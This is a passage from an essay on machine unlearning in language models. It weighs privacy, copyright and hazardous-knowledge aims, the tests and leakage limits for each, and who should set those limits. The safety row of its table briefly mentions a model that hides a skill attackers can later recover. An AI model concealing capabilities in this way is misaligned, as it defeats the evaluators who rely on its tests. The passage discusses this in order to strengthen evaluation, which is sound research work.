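It also depends on the attempts being independent. If 2 items in every 100 leaked every time and the rest never did, the team's chance of getting its one step would rise only from 5% to about 7%, though deletion requests would still fail. Real leaks can be this uneven. PMC's leakage rose from 1% in single answers to 15% in batches of 128, but it would have reached 72% if every answer had the same independent chance of leaking.

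### When two aims cover the same text

Suppose the training data contain letters that Nora Velt wrote to her sister about the sister's depression. Velt owns the copyright, as letter writers usually do, but the medical details mainly affect her sister's privacy.

If a chatbot tells a stranger in its own words that the sister was treated for depression, it reveals exactly what she wanted hidden without copying anything that copyright protects. Reciting Velt's paragraph about her roses would copy her writing but reveal almost nothing. Each answer therefore has to pass both the privacy test and the copyright test, because neither is always the stricter one.

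The two claims also need different forget sets. Velt's covers the letters and any copies of them, while her sister's covers everything that mentions the illness, whoever wrote it. Velt could license the letters for publication, but that would not settle her sister's claim. Copyright in the EU normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, while the GDPR does not apply to the dead, so the claims also end at different times.

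Copyright and safety can require different tests for the same text, such as a copyrighted laboratory manual that contains a dangerous procedure. Copyright covers the manual's wording and drawings but not the method it describes, so a clear restatement of the steps might be lawful even though it would be the most dangerous answer the model could give. Reciting the whole preface would infringe copyright but endanger no one. A licence from the publisher would solve only the copyright problem.

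The remedies can also conflict here. Bogen and colleagues point out that a system often needs information about the content it is supposed to block. A filter that holds the manual's text to recognise it would help with safety, but would leave the developer with another copy. The developer could instead remove the text from the model and train a separate classifier, on material from other sources, to recognise requests for the dangerous method.

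### Objections to separate standards

Developers might choose whichever aim is easiest to satisfy. A company whose model leaked Velt's address could say that it had only been trying to stop the model from reciting the club's membership list. The remedy is to let the request determine the aim. Velt asked for her data to be deleted, and a test for word-for-word copying does not show whether the company has met that request. Xu and colleagues require a developer to fix the scope of a request before testing, and they don't let the developer pass by leaving out the part that failed. The remedy works less well for hazardous knowledge, because there is often no outside request and the developer decides what to remove.

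Another objection is that everybody uses the same model. The address, the novel and the procedure are in the same parameters, and any user can ask for any of them. But a model can pass the test for one and fail it for another. The objection is right about access, because if the developer publishes the parameters, all three become available to people who can retrain the model. Xu and colleagues also note that a series of updates may bring back content that a model had already forgotten, so a developer who removes the novel in March should test Velt's address again in April.

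Outsiders may also be unable to tell which aim a developer had. A published claim of "98% forgotten" could refer to any row in the table. Fan and colleagues recommend keeping records of each intervention that an auditor can inspect. Those records should name the aim, the threat model and the limits, with dates that show when the developer chose them. Some details have to stay private, because a public list of deleted people or dangerous questions would itself do harm. Most outsiders would therefore have to trust the auditor. A single standard would also need an auditor, since nobody can check a leakage rate without seeing the questions.

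### One way of measuring, with different limits

The two positions can be reconciled, because one is mostly about how to test for leakage and the other about how much leakage to accept. A developer can test all the content a model was meant to forget by rewording questions, checking for reworded answers and asking repeatedly, and then set different leakage limits for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge.

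The pass condition that Xu and colleagues propose, mentioned earlier for deletion requests, can serve the other aims too. In simplified notation, it is

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p)

Q(h) ≥ η

D(h) ≤ κ

V is how much of the forgotten content's influence remains along a route p, such as the model itself or a stored document, under attack a and at time h after unlearning. V must not exceed ε. Q is how useful the system still is, and it must be at least η. D is how much the system's handling of unrelated material has changed, and it must be at most κ. All three conditions must hold for every route, attack and time on the list.

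The developer has to state the limits before judging the results. If the developer skips a test, the claim is unsupported, and a good average can't make up for one failure. A model that refuses everything would fail the conditions on usefulness and side effects.

The survey gives no numbers for these limits, but it says which checks should come first for each aim. The table restates the survey's entries in plainer terms.

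| Aim | What the developer removes | Checks that come first | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A person's identity, profile or conversations | Little influence remains; every required place is covered; recovery attempts fail | Someone can still recover the data |
| Copyright | A passage, document or whole domain | Little influence remains; related material survives; the model stays useful | Someone can still recover the protected expression |
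| Safety | A secret, behaviour or capability | Recovery attempts fail; little influence remains; the model stays useful | The model hides a skill that someone can bring back |

These priorities suit the four cases above. Related material matters for the novel because people may lawfully discuss its plot. Resistance to recovery comes first for safety because the attacker is persistent. The copyright row is doubtful because a developer accused of storing a copy would also need to show that determined attempts at recovery fail.

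*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another survey, shows how one formula can serve different aims. A request specifies which questions count, what the model must keep, and how to score answers from 0 to 1 by the extent to which they contain the forbidden content. The risk is the average score when the questions are asked in the most revealing way, and it must stay below a limit. For Velt, any answer that identifies her house would score 1. For *The Tide Clerk*, a recited page would score 1 and the year of publication would score 0.

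The formula still averages over questions, so for deletion requests the developer should apply it to each person separately. Testing a random sample instead tends to underestimate leakage, according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025).

To choose a limit, somebody has to decide how many attempts to expect and what chance of success to tolerate. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) treats these as two adjustable settings that people can choose according to how much risk they accept. With n independent attempts and a tolerated chance t of at least one success, the highest acceptable rate per attempt is

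r = 1 − (1 − t)^(1/n)

For Velt's address, 200 attempts and a tolerated chance of 5% give a limit of about 0.026% per attempt. A model that had never seen her data would reach 4% by guessing, so it wouldn't be sensible to set the tolerated chance lower than that. For the page of the novel, three attempts and a tolerated chance of 1% give a limit of 0.33%. For the dangerous step, 1,000 attempts and a tolerated chance of 1% give 0.001%. The plot fact needs no limit. The 2% leak is about 80, 6 and 2,000 times the three limits, respectively.

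Very low limits are hard to check. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a single leak. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem for exact text by feeding a passage to the model and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token, which works even for tiny probabilities. This doesn't work for reworded answers, because a fact can be stated in too many ways to add up all their probabilities. Since no practical test could confirm such a low limit for the dangerous step, a developer may have to rely on other safeguards as well as unlearning.

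### Who could set the limits

Researchers can measure leakage, but they have no special authority to decide how much Velt should accept. Bogen and colleagues want judges and policymakers to say what counts as a reasonable best effort in each field. They expect that a company that met this standard would not face massive fines if its model still produced something close to the removed data. Attention would turn, they think, to whether the company had taken reasonable steps.

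If a model leaks more than the limit allows, the company should have to repair it, however hard it tried the first time, because the leak is no less dangerous to Velt if the company was careful. The company's effort can then affect the penalty.

Data protection authorities are the natural choice for deletion requests because they already handle complaints and can ask how a leak would affect the person concerned. For copyright, courts can decide what counts as a copy, and publishers and developers can agree on stricter or looser terms in a licence or settlement. A court is unlikely to specify a leakage rate, so experts would have to turn its ruling into a test.

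Hazardous knowledge is the hardest case. Xu and colleagues distinguish between the parties that request, approve and carry out a removal, but allow one party to play all three roles. With dangerous capabilities, the developer often plays all three and also wants to release the model. A public body with some knowledge of likely attackers and no stake in the release would be better placed to set the limit. It would also have to see the test questions, which the developer can't safely publish.
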